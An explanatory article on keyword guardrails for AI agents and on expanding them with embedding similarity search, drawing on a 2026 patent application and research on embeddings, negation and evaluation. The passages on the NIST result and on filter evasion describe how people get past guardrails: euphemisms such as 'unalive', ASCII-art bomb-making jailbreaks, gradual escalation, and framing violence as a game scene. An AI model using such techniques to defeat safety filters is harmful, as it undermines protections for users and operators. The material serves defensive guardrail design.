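# Expanding keyword guardrails for AI agents with embedding similarity search

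## Keyword guardrails and the terms they miss

A keyword guardrail checks the text going into or coming out of an AI agent against a list of words and phrases, and blocks or flags the text if it contains any of them. The method is fast and takes little compute, and anyone who reads the list can tell why a given message was stopped, but it misses any term not on the list. Semantic expansion is meant to fix this by automatically adding terms of similar meaning. A US patent application of 30 April 2026, *Dynamic and Adaptive Semantic Guardrail Expansion for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents*, describes the procedure for agents and gives usable definitions of the basic terms.

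### Agents, filters and remedial actions

The 2026 application defines an AI agent as any software that uses artificial intelligence to perform a task autonomously, in pursuit of an objective set by a person or another system. One example is an assistant that answers employees' questions at a large company. A language model writes the replies, and the assistant can call outside programs, known as tools, such as a search over company documents or an e-mail account.

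A guardrail checks what an AI agent takes in, puts out or does. In the simplest case, it is a rule with one or more criteria, called guardrail elements, and a remedial action that follows when the text meets them. In a keyword guardrail, the elements are the listed words and phrases. The remedial action usually blocks the message, a tool call or access to some data, but the application also allows for shutting the agent down or starting a round of further training on human feedback.

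Suppose the company does not want the assistant to discuss job cuts before the official announcement, and puts "layoff" on the list. A filter on inputs checks the employee's question. A filter on outputs checks the reply, which matters when an innocent question, such as "What did the board talk about on Tuesday?", leads to a reply that reveals the job cuts. Between the two, the agent sends a request to the language model and a query to the document search. A filter on the query can stop the agent from fetching a confidential memo.

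Commercial products place guardrails at much the same points. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, from the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks on inputs, retrieved documents, dialogue flow, tool calls and outputs, with input and output checks the most common. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026), the release notes for its agent-building product, describes a harmful-content guardrail that runs before and after execution, at the agent, model or tool level. Plain word lists are also still in use. OutSystems' *New agent guardrail policies* (2026) reports that the software company added word and phrase filters to its agent platform in August 2026, alongside a separate kind of rule that detects forbidden topics by meaning.

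### Four ways to match a word

Whether a filter finds a word depends on how it compares the text with the list. For example, suppose "layoff" is still the only listed term and the filter checks this message: "Are the layoffs coming after the playoffs, or is the layof rumour only about redundancies?"

Exact matching splits the message into words and checks whether any word is identical to the listed term. A plural *s* and a typing error prevent a match, so the message goes through.

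Substring matching looks for "layoff" anywhere in the text, even inside another word. It matches "layoffs" but also "playoffs", so an employee asking only about the basketball playoffs would trigger the guardrail.

Lemmatising reduces every word to its dictionary form before the comparison. "Layoffs" becomes "layoff" and matches; "playoffs" becomes "playoff" and does not. The misspelt "layof" has no dictionary form and slips past. (Stemming, a cruder relative, chops endings off by rule and can reduce "organization" to "organ".)

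Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences in spelling. A common version counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. "Layof" and "layoffs" are each one edit away from "layoff", and "playoffs" is two away. With a limit of one edit, the filter matches the first two and correctly ignores "playoffs". With a limit of two, it wrongly matches "playoffs" as well. The same error occurs at a limit of one if the filter lemmatises first, because "playoffs" becomes "playoff", which is one edit away from "layoff".

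None of these four methods can match "redundancies", at any setting, without also matching a large number of unrelated words. They all work on spelling, and "redundancy" is related to "layoff" only in meaning.

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a working filter of the lemmatised kind. Cosmos is a set of models that generate video of physical scenes for people who train robots and self-driving cars. It is not an agent, but an agent would use a similar input filter. The filter reduces each word of a user's prompt to its root with WordNetLemmatizer, which relies on a lexical database of English. It then compares the results with a hard-coded blocklist and rejects the whole prompt on a single match. NVIDIA describes the list as large and comprehensive but gives no error rate for it. The designers evidently did not expect the list to suffice, since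 they added a second check called Aegis, a language model that NVIDIA trained to sort prompts into categories of risk such as violence, weapons and harassment. The blocklist handles explicitly unsafe words, leaving Aegis to handle prompts whose danger lies in their overall meaning.

### Counting the errors

A guardrail produces a false positive when it activates on something that should have passed, and a false negative when it fails to activate on something it should have caught. Suppose the company's assistant receives 1,000 messages, 50 of which concern the job cuts. The filter activates on 40 messages, of which 30 are about the cuts and ten are false positives (perhaps questions about layoffs at a competitor). The other 20 messages about the cuts go through and are false negatives.

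Precision is the share of matches that are correct, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of messages that should match that the filter does match, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor guide in comparison, because most messages should not match. This filter decides correctly on 970 of 1,000 messages, but a filter that never matched anything would still be correct on 950.

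If adding "redundancy" to the list catches 12 more messages about the cuts and 20 from engineers asking about backup servers, recall rises to 42 out of 50, or 84%, but precision drops to 42 out of 72, or 58%. Any method for expanding a keyword list therefore has to be judged on both recall and precision.

Recall is also much harder to measure than precision. Measuring precision requires reading only the 40 messages that set off the filter, while measuring recall also requires reading a good sample of the 960 that did not. People blocked by mistake may well complain, but nothing in the log marks a missed message, so a company can use a list with poor recall for a long time without finding out.

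### Why people leave terms out

*Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) reports an experiment on how well people can list keywords for a familiar topic. The researchers described a set of 10,000 Twitter posts to 43 participants, mostly political science undergraduates at a selective college. The posts contained the word "healthcare" and dated from around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare. The researchers asked participants to list keywords that would select the posts about Obamacare and leave out the others. Participants could look at a sample of the posts, and the researchers asked them to consult nothing else. A second round was about the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013.

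The median participant listed 8 words for Obamacare and 7 for the bombings, and no two participants wrote the same list. Together, the 43 participants came up with 149 different words for Obamacare, 66% of which occurred to only one person. For the bombings, 59% of the words occurred to only one person.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for guardrails. The 149 words include "north", "may" and "annoying", and leaving those out was not a mistake. Students with no stake in the outcome may also try less hard than a compliance officer would. The lack of overlap between the lists is harder to dismiss. When King and colleagues used each of the 43 lists to retrieve posts about the bombings, the average emotional tone of the posts ranged from strongly negative to fairly positive, depending on the list. Two people writing the same guardrail would presumably block different messages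 too.

Almost all the words on the lists are recognisably related to their topic once one sees them, so ignorance of the words was not the cause. King and colleagues point to part-list cuing, a well-supported finding in the psychology of memory that one word from a set helps people remember others, but several words at once inhibit recall of the rest. Someone who has just typed ten keywords is therefore likely to struggle to think of an eleventh, but would recognise it immediately if somebody else suggested it. The researchers argue that even a randomly ordered list of candidates would greatly help a person choosing keywords.

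Vocabulary also changes after the list is finished. Supporters of "gay marriage" began to speak of "marriage equality". After the Boston bombings, people who followed #BostonBombings lost track of the conversation when locals switched to #BostonStrong and outsiders to #PrayForBoston. Sometimes people change terms deliberately to evade a filter. After the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, Chinese social media sites censored his name, and users soon wrote "AWW" instead, or the Chinese word for "love", which sounds like "ai". These examples all come from King and colleagues, and nobody writing the original lists could have been expected to guess the new terms. The 2026 application adds that manual updates have become impractical because there are now so many agents, each with its own guardrails.

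### The NIST result on finite guardrails

Better memory and more frequent updates would make a list longer but could never make it complete, according to a result from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that some adversarial prompts, messages built to get past guardrails, will succeed against any finite set of them. The paper, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026), adapts Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

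The proof treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a proof it can verify. For the ideal case, it assumes that prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because putting a harmless sentence in front of the longest one would produce a longer forbidden prompt. For any number *n*, the statement "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n*" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length *n* or less and each prints at most one prompt.

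Suppose the checker could verify, for even one forbidden prompt *x*, that no program shorter than *n* bits prints *x*. Then a small program could run through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker approved a pair, and print that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down (some 20 bits for a million), so for large *n* the program is shorter than *n* bits. This contradicts the statement the checker has just verified. The checker can therefore never verify any such statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

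Vassilev takes this familiar argument about program length from a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Because there are truths that the checker cannot prove, the paper concludes that some harmful prompts will get past the guardrail, but this does not follow without further assumptions. A guardrail that blocks every message is finite and lets no harmful prompt through. It is useless, but the proof does not rule it out. The version for real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, has an additional weakness. In one of its two cases, the unprovable statement is false, so no sound checker could prove it anyway.

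The conclusion also holds for keyword lists, for a simpler reason. Any list that still allows ordinary conversation also allows people to describe a listed thing in other words, or to agree on a new name for it within the message. Vassilev cites a very similar attack, in which the attackers drew figures out of keyboard characters, added plain-language instructions for decoding them, and got past guardrails on bomb-making. Other attacks in his survey barely depend on vocabulary, such as extreme politeness or a conversation that escalates so gradually that each message looks harmless. A list expanded from ten terms to ten thousand is still finite, and both the theorem and the simpler argument apply to it unchanged.

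The list is still worth updating. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find the prompts that work, and Vassilev points out that each new rule can block prompts that got past the old ones. In its June 2026 announcement, NIST therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. Most people who get past a keyword filter are not attacking anything, though. The employee who writes "redundancies" is using the ordinary British word for layoffs, and a longer list might catch many of these missing terms.

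### The idea of semantic expansion

Semantic expansion automates the task that participants in the keyword experiment did badly, coming up with candidate terms. It converts each base keyword, a term that a person put on the list, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts used in similar ways get similar numbers. It then searches a large store of embeddings for the terms whose numbers are closest and adds those terms to the filter. For "layoff", it would ideally add "redundancy" and "downsizing". The result is still a word list, so when the filter makes a mistake, a person can see which word caused it and remove that word. King and colleagues see this as an advantage of keyword methods generally. The procedure assumes, without checking, that two terms with similar numbers belong under the same rule, and whether the added terms belong in the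 filter depends on that assumption.

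## What it means for two terms to be close in embedding space

A model learns the numbers in an embedding from large amounts of text. What it means for two terms to be close depends on the task the model was trained on.

### How models learn embeddings

The method that made word embeddings popular is word2vec. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, used it to learn embeddings from 1.6 billion words of text in less than a day. In the version known as skip-gram, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) develops further, the training task is to predict nearby words. The program moves through the text and takes each word in turn as the target. The words within a few positions of the target are its context. Every word in the vocabulary has two lists of numbers, T for its appearances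 as a target and C for its appearances as context. The model computes the probability of finding context word *c* near target word *w* as

p(c | w) = exp(C(c) · T(w)) / Σₓ exp(C(x) · T(w))

The dot means the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over every word *x* in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the numbers a little at a time to give higher probability to the words that actually occurred, and the finished T list serves as the word's embedding.

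Suppose "notice", "package" and "staff" often appear near "layoff" in American texts and near "redundancy" in British ones. Each time one of them does, training moves T(layoff) or T(redundancy) slightly towards C(notice), C(package) or C(staff). T(layoff) and T(redundancy) end up close together, even though no training step compared them and the two words may never have appeared in the same sentence. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) describes this as the reason why words from similar contexts move closer together.

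Most current embedding models are sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and a paraphrase. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, give a commonly used formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

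Here s⁺ is the similarity between a sentence and its partner, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the sentence and some other text. If the partner scores 0.8 and two other texts score 0.3 and 0.1, the fraction is 0.48 and the loss is 0.74. Raising the partner's score to 0.9 and lowering the others to 0.1 and 0 reduces the loss to 0.62.

In the standard set-up, the other texts are the partners of other sentences, picked at random. Nearly all are about something else, so a model can do well by recognising the topic. It seldom has to distinguish a sentence from its negation, which probably explains some of the errors below.

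### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *a*. For example, the embeddings (2,1), (4,2) and (1,2) have only two numbers each. The dot product of (2,1) and (4,2) is 2×4 + 1×2 = 10. Their lengths are √5 and √20, which multiply to 10, so the cosine similarity is 10/10, or 1.0. The dot product of (2,1) and (1,2) is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. Their lengths are both √5, which multiply to 5, so the cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8.

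The embeddings (2,1) and (4,2) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, because they point in the same direction and cosine similarity ignores length. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean the same thing in every model, because some models produce high scores for almost every pair of terms.

### The argument for adding a nearby term

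Spelled out, the argument for putting a nearby term on a block list has three premises:

1. Terms that people use in similar ways get close embeddings.
2. Terms with close embeddings have similar meanings.
3. Terms with similar meanings belong under the same rule.

The search assumes that a term belongs on the list if its embedding is close to that of a base keyword. It misses relevant terms when words used in similar ways don't have close embeddings, which lowers recall. It also adds terms that don't belong when words with different meanings have close embeddings, or when words with similar meanings need different rules, which lowers precision.

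### Lone keywords, common words and arbitrary scores

Word2vec learns only from how words are used, so words with similar usage get close embeddings almost by construction. Current models are less dependable for keyword lists because they have rarely been trained on single words without a surrounding sentence.

Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, tested seven current embedding models on bare words. One test, MEN-3000, consists of 3,000 word pairs that people rated for how related the words are. Ranjan ranked the pairs by cosine similarity and computed the rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Five of the models scored between 0.74 and 0.78. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.44, and the commercial model voyage-3 scored 0.10.

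Putting "Represent the semantic concept:" in front of each word raised voyage-3's score to 0.83. Adding a space on either side of the word raised it to 0.52, though that change can hardly have anything to do with meaning. Ranjan picked the best of eight input formats using the same word pairs that produced the scores, which inflates the smaller gains, and the phrase that helped voyage-3 slightly lowered the scores of two other models. But the failure on bare words is too large for that selection to explain. Anyone who expands a keyword list with an off-the-shelf model should first check that the model can handle single words.

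A lone keyword also does not show which sense was intended. "Redundancy" can mean a job loss or a backup server. Word2vec gives the word one embedding, which mixes both senses in whatever proportion they had in the training text. A sentence encoder can distinguish them in "The redundancies take effect in March", but "redundancy" alone provides no context, so its neighbours may include "failover" along with "downsizing". When people compare two words, the second usually makes clear which sense of the first is relevant, as Hill and colleagues point out. A vector database cannot use this context, because the model computed each embedding separately before the comparison.

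A word's frequency can also distort its similarity scores. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence. Experts had labelled about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water", by whether the word has the same sense in both. Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as "same sense" if the cosine similarity was at least 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training data. For the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same sense, but the cutoff classed only 25% that way. The effect remained after they controlled for the number of senses (frequent words tend to have more), the part of speech and whether the word had the same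 form in both sentences.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that BERT spreads the embeddings of a common word over a larger region, so two uses of the word can be far apart even when they mean the same thing. If the same held for keyword expansion, the search would tend to miss everyday synonyms, which matter most. It is unclear whether it does, because the result concerns words inside sentences, in one version of BERT that predates current sentence encoders. They also found that adding word frequency to a model of human similarity ratings improved its predictions only minimally.

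Word2vec-type embeddings have a different frequency problem. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), words of similar frequency are closer together than their meanings justify, and some words are close to a very large number of others. A word with that many neighbors could appear as an expansion term for many of the keywords on the list.

A more basic objection is that some cosine scores are arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. Such a model gives each user and each film an embedding and uses their dot product to predict what the user will watch. For example, a user might have the embedding (3,1) and two films might have (2,1) and (1,2). The dot products are 7 and 5, and the cosine similarity of the two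 films is 0.8, as above. Multiplying the first number of every film by 3 and dividing the first number of every user by 3 changes the user to (1,1) and the films to (6,1) and (3,2). The dot products are still 7 and 5, but the cosine similarity of the films has risen to 0.91. Both sets of embeddings give the same predictions, so the data cannot show which score is right.

Whether training leaves this freedom to rescale depends on regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that keeps a model from fitting noise. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and film embeddings, rescaling doesn't change the penalty, and the cosine scores are arbitrary. In an extreme case, every film can have a similarity of 0 with every other film. If the penalty applies to the user and film embeddings separately, the solution is unique and so are the scores, though Steck and colleagues don't establish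 whether those scores are the best ones.

Steck and colleagues' proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but they do not show it. They suggest training the model on cosine similarity as a remedy, and the sentence-encoder loss that Truong and colleagues use does this. The objection therefore applies most strongly to embeddings trained on raw dot products, such as word2vec, although Steck and colleagues acknowledge that word2vec's similarities have been good in practice. It is hard to know whether the objection applies to commercial models because, according to Ranjan, OpenAI, Cohere and Voyage AI do not publish how they train theirs.

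### Related words and opposites

Even a model that captures usage perfectly may give close embeddings to terms with different meanings. Suppose again that the company does not want its assistant to discuss job cuts. Several quite different relations to "layoff" bear on whether a term should join it on the list:

| Term | Relation to "layoff" | Should the filter include it? |
|---|---|---|
| "redundancy" | Nearly the same meaning | Yes |
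| "severance" | Related, with a different meaning | Perhaps |
| "hiring" | Opposite | No |
| "Project Maple", the company's code name for the cuts | None in ordinary language | Yes |

Hill and colleagues built the SimLex-999 test to separate similarity from relatedness. They had 500 US residents rate 999 word pairs for similarity alone, after explaining that a car and a tyre are related but not similar. On an older test, WordSim-353, "coffee" and "cup" scored 6.8 out of 10, although the drink and the container have very little in common. On SimLex-999, strongly associated pairs can score very low, such as "smart" and "dumb", which got 0.6 out of 10.

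Any two raters' rankings had an average correlation of 0.67. The embedding models of the time scored between 0.10 and 0.41, and all of them did better on tests of relatedness. Their scores were even lower on the one-third of word pairs that people associate most strongly. This would be expected of models that learn from neighbouring words, because words like "coffee" and "cup" often appear side by side.

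Current models do much better. In Ranjan's test, the five models that worked well on bare words scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on SimLex-999, and all seven scored between 0.57 and 0.69 with the best input format. That is still below the average human rater, who scores 0.78 against the whole group's ranking. On relatedness, the best of the same models scored 0.86.

This bias is harmless or even useful for some guardrails. A rule against a whole topic, such as the job cuts, benefits from related words like "severance" because people use them when discussing layoffs, but a rule against a particular insult doesn't benefit from words that merely occur near it. Cosine similarity gives high scores to both synonyms and related words, so whoever sets up the expansion needs to know which kind of rule it is for.

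Words with opposite meanings can also be close in embedding space. People write "expensive restaurant" and "cheap restaurant" in much the same sentences, so "expensive" and "cheap" get similar embeddings. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Expanding the keyword "expensive" with all five would add two words that mean the opposite, "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

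Counter-fitting adjusts finished embeddings using dictionaries. It pushes listed antonyms apart until the angle between them is at least 90 degrees and pulls listed synonyms together. It also discourages moving words further from their old neighbours. With about 12,800 antonym pairs and 31,800 synonym pairs, it took less than two minutes on a laptop. It raised GloVe's SimLex-999 score from 0.41 to 0.58 and removed "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the neighbours of "expensive".

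Mrkšić and colleagues then used the embeddings for a task very close to keyword expansion. A program that tracked what users of a restaurant-finding service wanted could recognise only exact words, so they gave it a list of rephrasings for each option, made up of every word within a certain distance. The program's score rose from 68.6 to 72.5 with plain GloVe embeddings and to 73.4 with counter-fitted ones. Most of the gain came from plain expansion, even though its lists included opposites. For a tourist information service, most of the gain came from counter-fitting. The score rose from 60.5 to only 60.9 with plain embeddings but reached 62.8 with counter-fitted ones, so unsafe neighbours evidently do more harm in some vocabularies than in others.

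*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) found that the cosine similarities of synonyms and antonyms still have much the same distribution, so no cutoff on the score would separate them well. The paper compared thousands of synonym and antonym pairs in five sets of embeddings, including word2vec, GloVe and two current models from OpenAI. The embeddings do contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of pairs. A small neural network using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large classified about 85% of the pairs correctly, even when none of the test words had occurred in its training pairs. A linear classifier on the same embeddings was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

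This suggests adding a trained filter after the search. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) did this for Turkish in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They took 15 million terms, looked up the 100 nearest neighbours of each and kept the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.70, which left about 1.3 billion pairs. A classifier then sorted these into synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms, which are members of the same category, like "cat" and "dog". About 520 million pairs passed as synonyms, so the filter rejected some 60% of what the similarity search had accepted, even though they had trained the embedding model specifically on Turkish synonyms.

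The 60% is only a rough error rate, because the classifier makes mistakes, discarded pairs it classified with low confidence, and was trained mostly on labels from another language model. The cutoff of 0.70 was also deliberately low. But the researchers report that raising it often fails to keep opposites out, which fits Luisto's finding that the two distributions overlap.

### Negation

Keyword lists contain phrases as well as single words, and changing one word can reverse a phrase's meaning. A filter that blocks "disable the audit log" should probably not block "enable the audit log".

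*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tests whether current sentence encoders distinguish a sentence from its negation. It uses sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, along with a program-generated negation of the first sentence in each pair. People rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. One encoder, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave this pair 0.82 but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94.

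In 52% of cases across all the models, the negated sentence was closer to the original than a roughly equivalent sentence was. When the other sentence was almost fully equivalent, it was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. When it was about a different topic, the negation was closer in 99% of cases. A negated sentence is still about the same topic, and topic appears to dominate the score.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same weakness in a safety check already in use in an agent system. The check compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. It raised no alarm for any of them, and the lowest score was 0.83. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored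 0.96.

Frias argues that the similarity score mostly tracks how much of the wording has changed. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all the words, so the reversal can score higher. Frias tested this with reversals and paraphrases that kept equal amounts of the original wording. On these, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons. An encoder can therefore represent a reversal, even if differences in wording usually outweigh it. The experiment was small, with ten pairs for each condition and a single annotator, and the encoder in the deployed check performed no better than chance on the broader version of the test.

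Phrases in a keyword list are therefore more likely than single words to have their similarity scores inflated by shared wording. "Disable the audit log" and "enable the audit log" share almost all of their words, while "layoff" and "hiring" share none.

Further training can reduce the similarity between a sentence and its negation, but it can also make retrieval worse. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet, a popular sentence encoder, to push sentences away from their negations. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity between the first sentence and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The average score on four tests of negation rose from 32 to 54. The average over 56 general tests fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but the retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8.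 Keyword expansion is a retrieval task, so a model that handles negation better could find fewer of the terms missing from the keyword list.

### When similar terms need different rules

Suppose the company puts "suicide" on the list to keep its assistant from describing methods. "Suicide prevention" contains the same word and appears in many of the same texts, so its embedding is very likely to be close. But an employee who asks about suicide prevention should get an answer, preferably with a crisis line's phone number.

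Expanding the list would do damage by adding neighbours of "suicide" that do not contain the word, such as "crisis line" or "bereavement counselling". The guardrail would then stop messages with these terms, which it previously let through. Adding "suicide prevention" would not stop any more messages, because a filter that looks for "suicide" already stops every message containing the longer phrase.

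If the guardrail passes messages to a trained counsellor instead of blocking them, "crisis line" and "bereavement counselling" probably belong on its list. The embeddings are the same under either rule, because the company's rule played no part in training the model. A better embedding model would not help, because it would still lack information about what the company wants. That information has to come from a person who reviews the candidates, or from context markers, which are conditions that limit a term's rule to certain contexts.

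A term can be an exact synonym of a guardrail keyword and still be a bad addition to the list. "Diamorphine" is the medical name for heroin, and British hospitals prescribe it for severe pain. A guardrail against drug dealing should include "heroin" and its street names, but adding "diamorphine" to the list for a hospital's assistant would mostly block doctors and nurses.

Mrkšić and colleagues met a milder version of this problem in their restaurant service. "Chinese" and "Indian" are not antonyms, but a person who asks for one kind of food does not want the other. The researchers therefore treated all competing options as antonyms, and concluded that this knowledge of the application mattered at least as much as the quality of the original embeddings.

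Terms can also belong under the same rule without having similar embeddings. If a company uses "Project Maple" as a code name for layoffs, an off-the-shelf model is unlikely to place it near "layoff", because the public text it was trained on does not use the name that way. Someone who knows what the name means has to add it to the keyword list manually.

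## How a keyword is expanded: the reference database and the search

The 2026 patent application *Dynamic and Adaptive Semantic Guardrail Expansion for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* describes every step from a base keyword to a finished rule. It reports no experiment, and its publication does not show that the method works, because patent offices publish applications before deciding whether to grant them. Its broadest claim covers any search for elements of similar meaning, followed by generating context markers and new rules. Embeddings and the vector database appear only in a narrower claim, but they are the main search method in the description.

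### From base keyword to finished rule

The procedure starts with an agent's existing guardrails, which may apply to that agent alone, a particular user, the organisation or the whole platform. The software splits each guardrail into its elements, such as "self-harm" and "overdose".

An embedding model converts each element into an embedding. The software compares this embedding with the reference embeddings in the vector database, which come from the same model, and retrieves the terms whose embeddings are close enough. In the application's example, "self-harm" retrieves "suicide", "unalive", "hurt myself" and "end it". ("Unalive" is social media slang that people use to get around filters on words like "kill" and "suicide".) The example illustrates what the search should find and is not a test result.

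Some of these terms are safer to block than others. "Unalive" rarely occurs except as a euphemism, but an employee might well use "end it" in a message such as "The meeting is running late, can we end it at four?" The next step therefore attaches context markers. The application gives the example of "kill", which is harmless in "kill process ABC" and alarming in "I want to kill someone". It proposes using sentiment analysis to tell such contexts apart.

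The software then combines each term with one or more markers to make a rule, such as "block 'end it' when the user is talking about their own life". The rule can use exact matching, fuzzy matching or a search pattern. Fuzzy matching is risky for short expansion terms, because "send it" and "and it" are both one edit away from "end it". If the marker fails, the rule could block many ordinary messages.

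Each rule has a confidence score calculated from the scores of its term and markers, and the software discards any rule that scores below a cutoff. The application does not give a formula for the score. Each rule also has a priority, which determines which rule applies when two conflict.

### Approval, version history and rollback

In the application, an administrator can approve, change or reject the new rules, or the software can add them to the agent automatically. During review, the administrator can see which base guardrail each rule came from and the confidence level the software assigned to it.

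Reviewing candidates is easier than thinking of keywords, but it still takes time. If an agent has 50 base keywords and the search returns 20 terms for each, reviewing the 1,000 candidates at five seconds each would take about 83 minutes. That is acceptable once, but not every month for 200 agents. The application lets administrators approve rules in batches and send them to several agents at once. This saves time mainly because people can approve terms without reading them.

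Administrators can also test the rules on a copy of the agent in a test environment. They supply some messages that should pass and others that should not, and the software calculates precision and recall. The results depend on the test messages. If the forbidden examples come from the keyword list, the test will not reveal terms missing from it.

A second database, the expansion database, stores every version of each agent's guardrails. If an expansion makes an agent worse, the administrator can restore an earlier version. The database also records where each rule came from, so someone who finds that "end it" is blocking ordinary messages can trace that rule to the keyword "self-harm".

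Rolling back restores the old list but doesn't change the vector database. The reference embedding of "end it" is still there, so the next expansion of "self-harm" will find it again unless someone has removed it, raised the threshold or recorded the rejection. The application lets moderators correct the stored relationships between terms, which could prevent this.

### Expansion before deployment and during a session

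Expansion can happen when a developer creates or deploys an agent, or later at regular intervals. The application also describes expansion during a session, after a message arrives and before the agent checks it. The agent sends its base guardrails to the expansion software, receives the expanded ones and applies them to the message. It may then block a message that would have passed the base guardrails.

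It is unclear what this achieves. The software expands the guardrails, not the message, so if the database has not changed since last night, the search will return the same terms. The only new information is the conversation, which can help to choose context markers.

The conversation can also loosen a rule. In one of the application's examples, a harmless message would trigger a base guardrail written for other contexts, and the expansion returns a modified guardrail that lets the message through. This would reduce false positives, but it also lets users influence the rule that applies to them through what they write. An attacker might describe a violent plan as a scene in a video game. Nobody has time to approve new rules between a question and its answer, so in practice rules created during a session must be incorporated automatically. For most keyword lists, expanding overnight and having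 someone review the result seems better.

### What the database holds

The search can return only terms that are already in the vector database. In the application, these are guardrail elements from other agents on the platform, or from a subset of trusted agents. Expanding "self-harm" therefore finds "unalive" only if someone has already put it on a list or monitoring has added it.

The monitoring software analyses how often different groups of users write particular terms, and adds distinctive ones to the database. Separately, the software can search past messages for wording that people have used to evade guardrails, and flag new patterns for an administrator. Without monitoring, expansion mostly shares existing knowledge between agents, so it would find nothing on a new platform with no lists.

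Sharing can still be very useful. In the keyword experiment by King and colleagues, a database of all the participants' lists would have given each person many words they had missed. It would also have contained some irrelevant words, but a similarity search should leave most of them out. New agents benefit most, because their developers can start with terms that others have found over years of use.

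A poor entry can spread in the same way. Suppose an administrator adds "transition" to a human resources assistant's list because managers at the company use it as a euphemism for job cuts. If the software incorporates new rules automatically, the next expansion may add "transition" to the list of every agent that already has "layoff", including a help-desk assistant whose users write about the transition to new laptops.

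Shared lists are not unusual. OutSystems, for example, applies the word and phrase filters in its custom policies as a baseline across all of an organisation's agents. But a system administrator writes that list knowing it will apply everywhere, whereas the person who added "transition" was thinking of a single assistant.

The search can also add a term from one kind of rule to another. If one agent passes messages containing "crisis line" to a counsellor, another agent that blocks "suicide" may retrieve "crisis line" and block people who are looking for help. A simple precaution would be to store the remedial action with each element and search only elements with the same action.

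The application allows the software to expand an agent's guardrails many times. If each round treats the terms added in the previous round as new base keywords, the list can drift away from the original meaning. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, so a term two steps away can be 74 degrees from the original keyword (a similarity of 0.28), and a term three steps away can be 111 degrees from it (a similarity of −0.35). These are the worst cases, but a chain such as "self-harm", "end it", "finish it", "complete the task" is easy to imagine. The software can avoid this drift by keeping the terms that a person originally listed separate from the additions and expanding only the original terms.

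The shared database could also expose confidential information, because a blocklist can reveal what a company wants to hide. An entry such as "Project Maple redundancies" would be close to "layoff" because of its last word, so anyone reviewing candidates for another agent could see it. The application says that knowledge will transfer between domains and that each organisation's data will stay separate, but it does not explain how to do both.

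### Other reference sets

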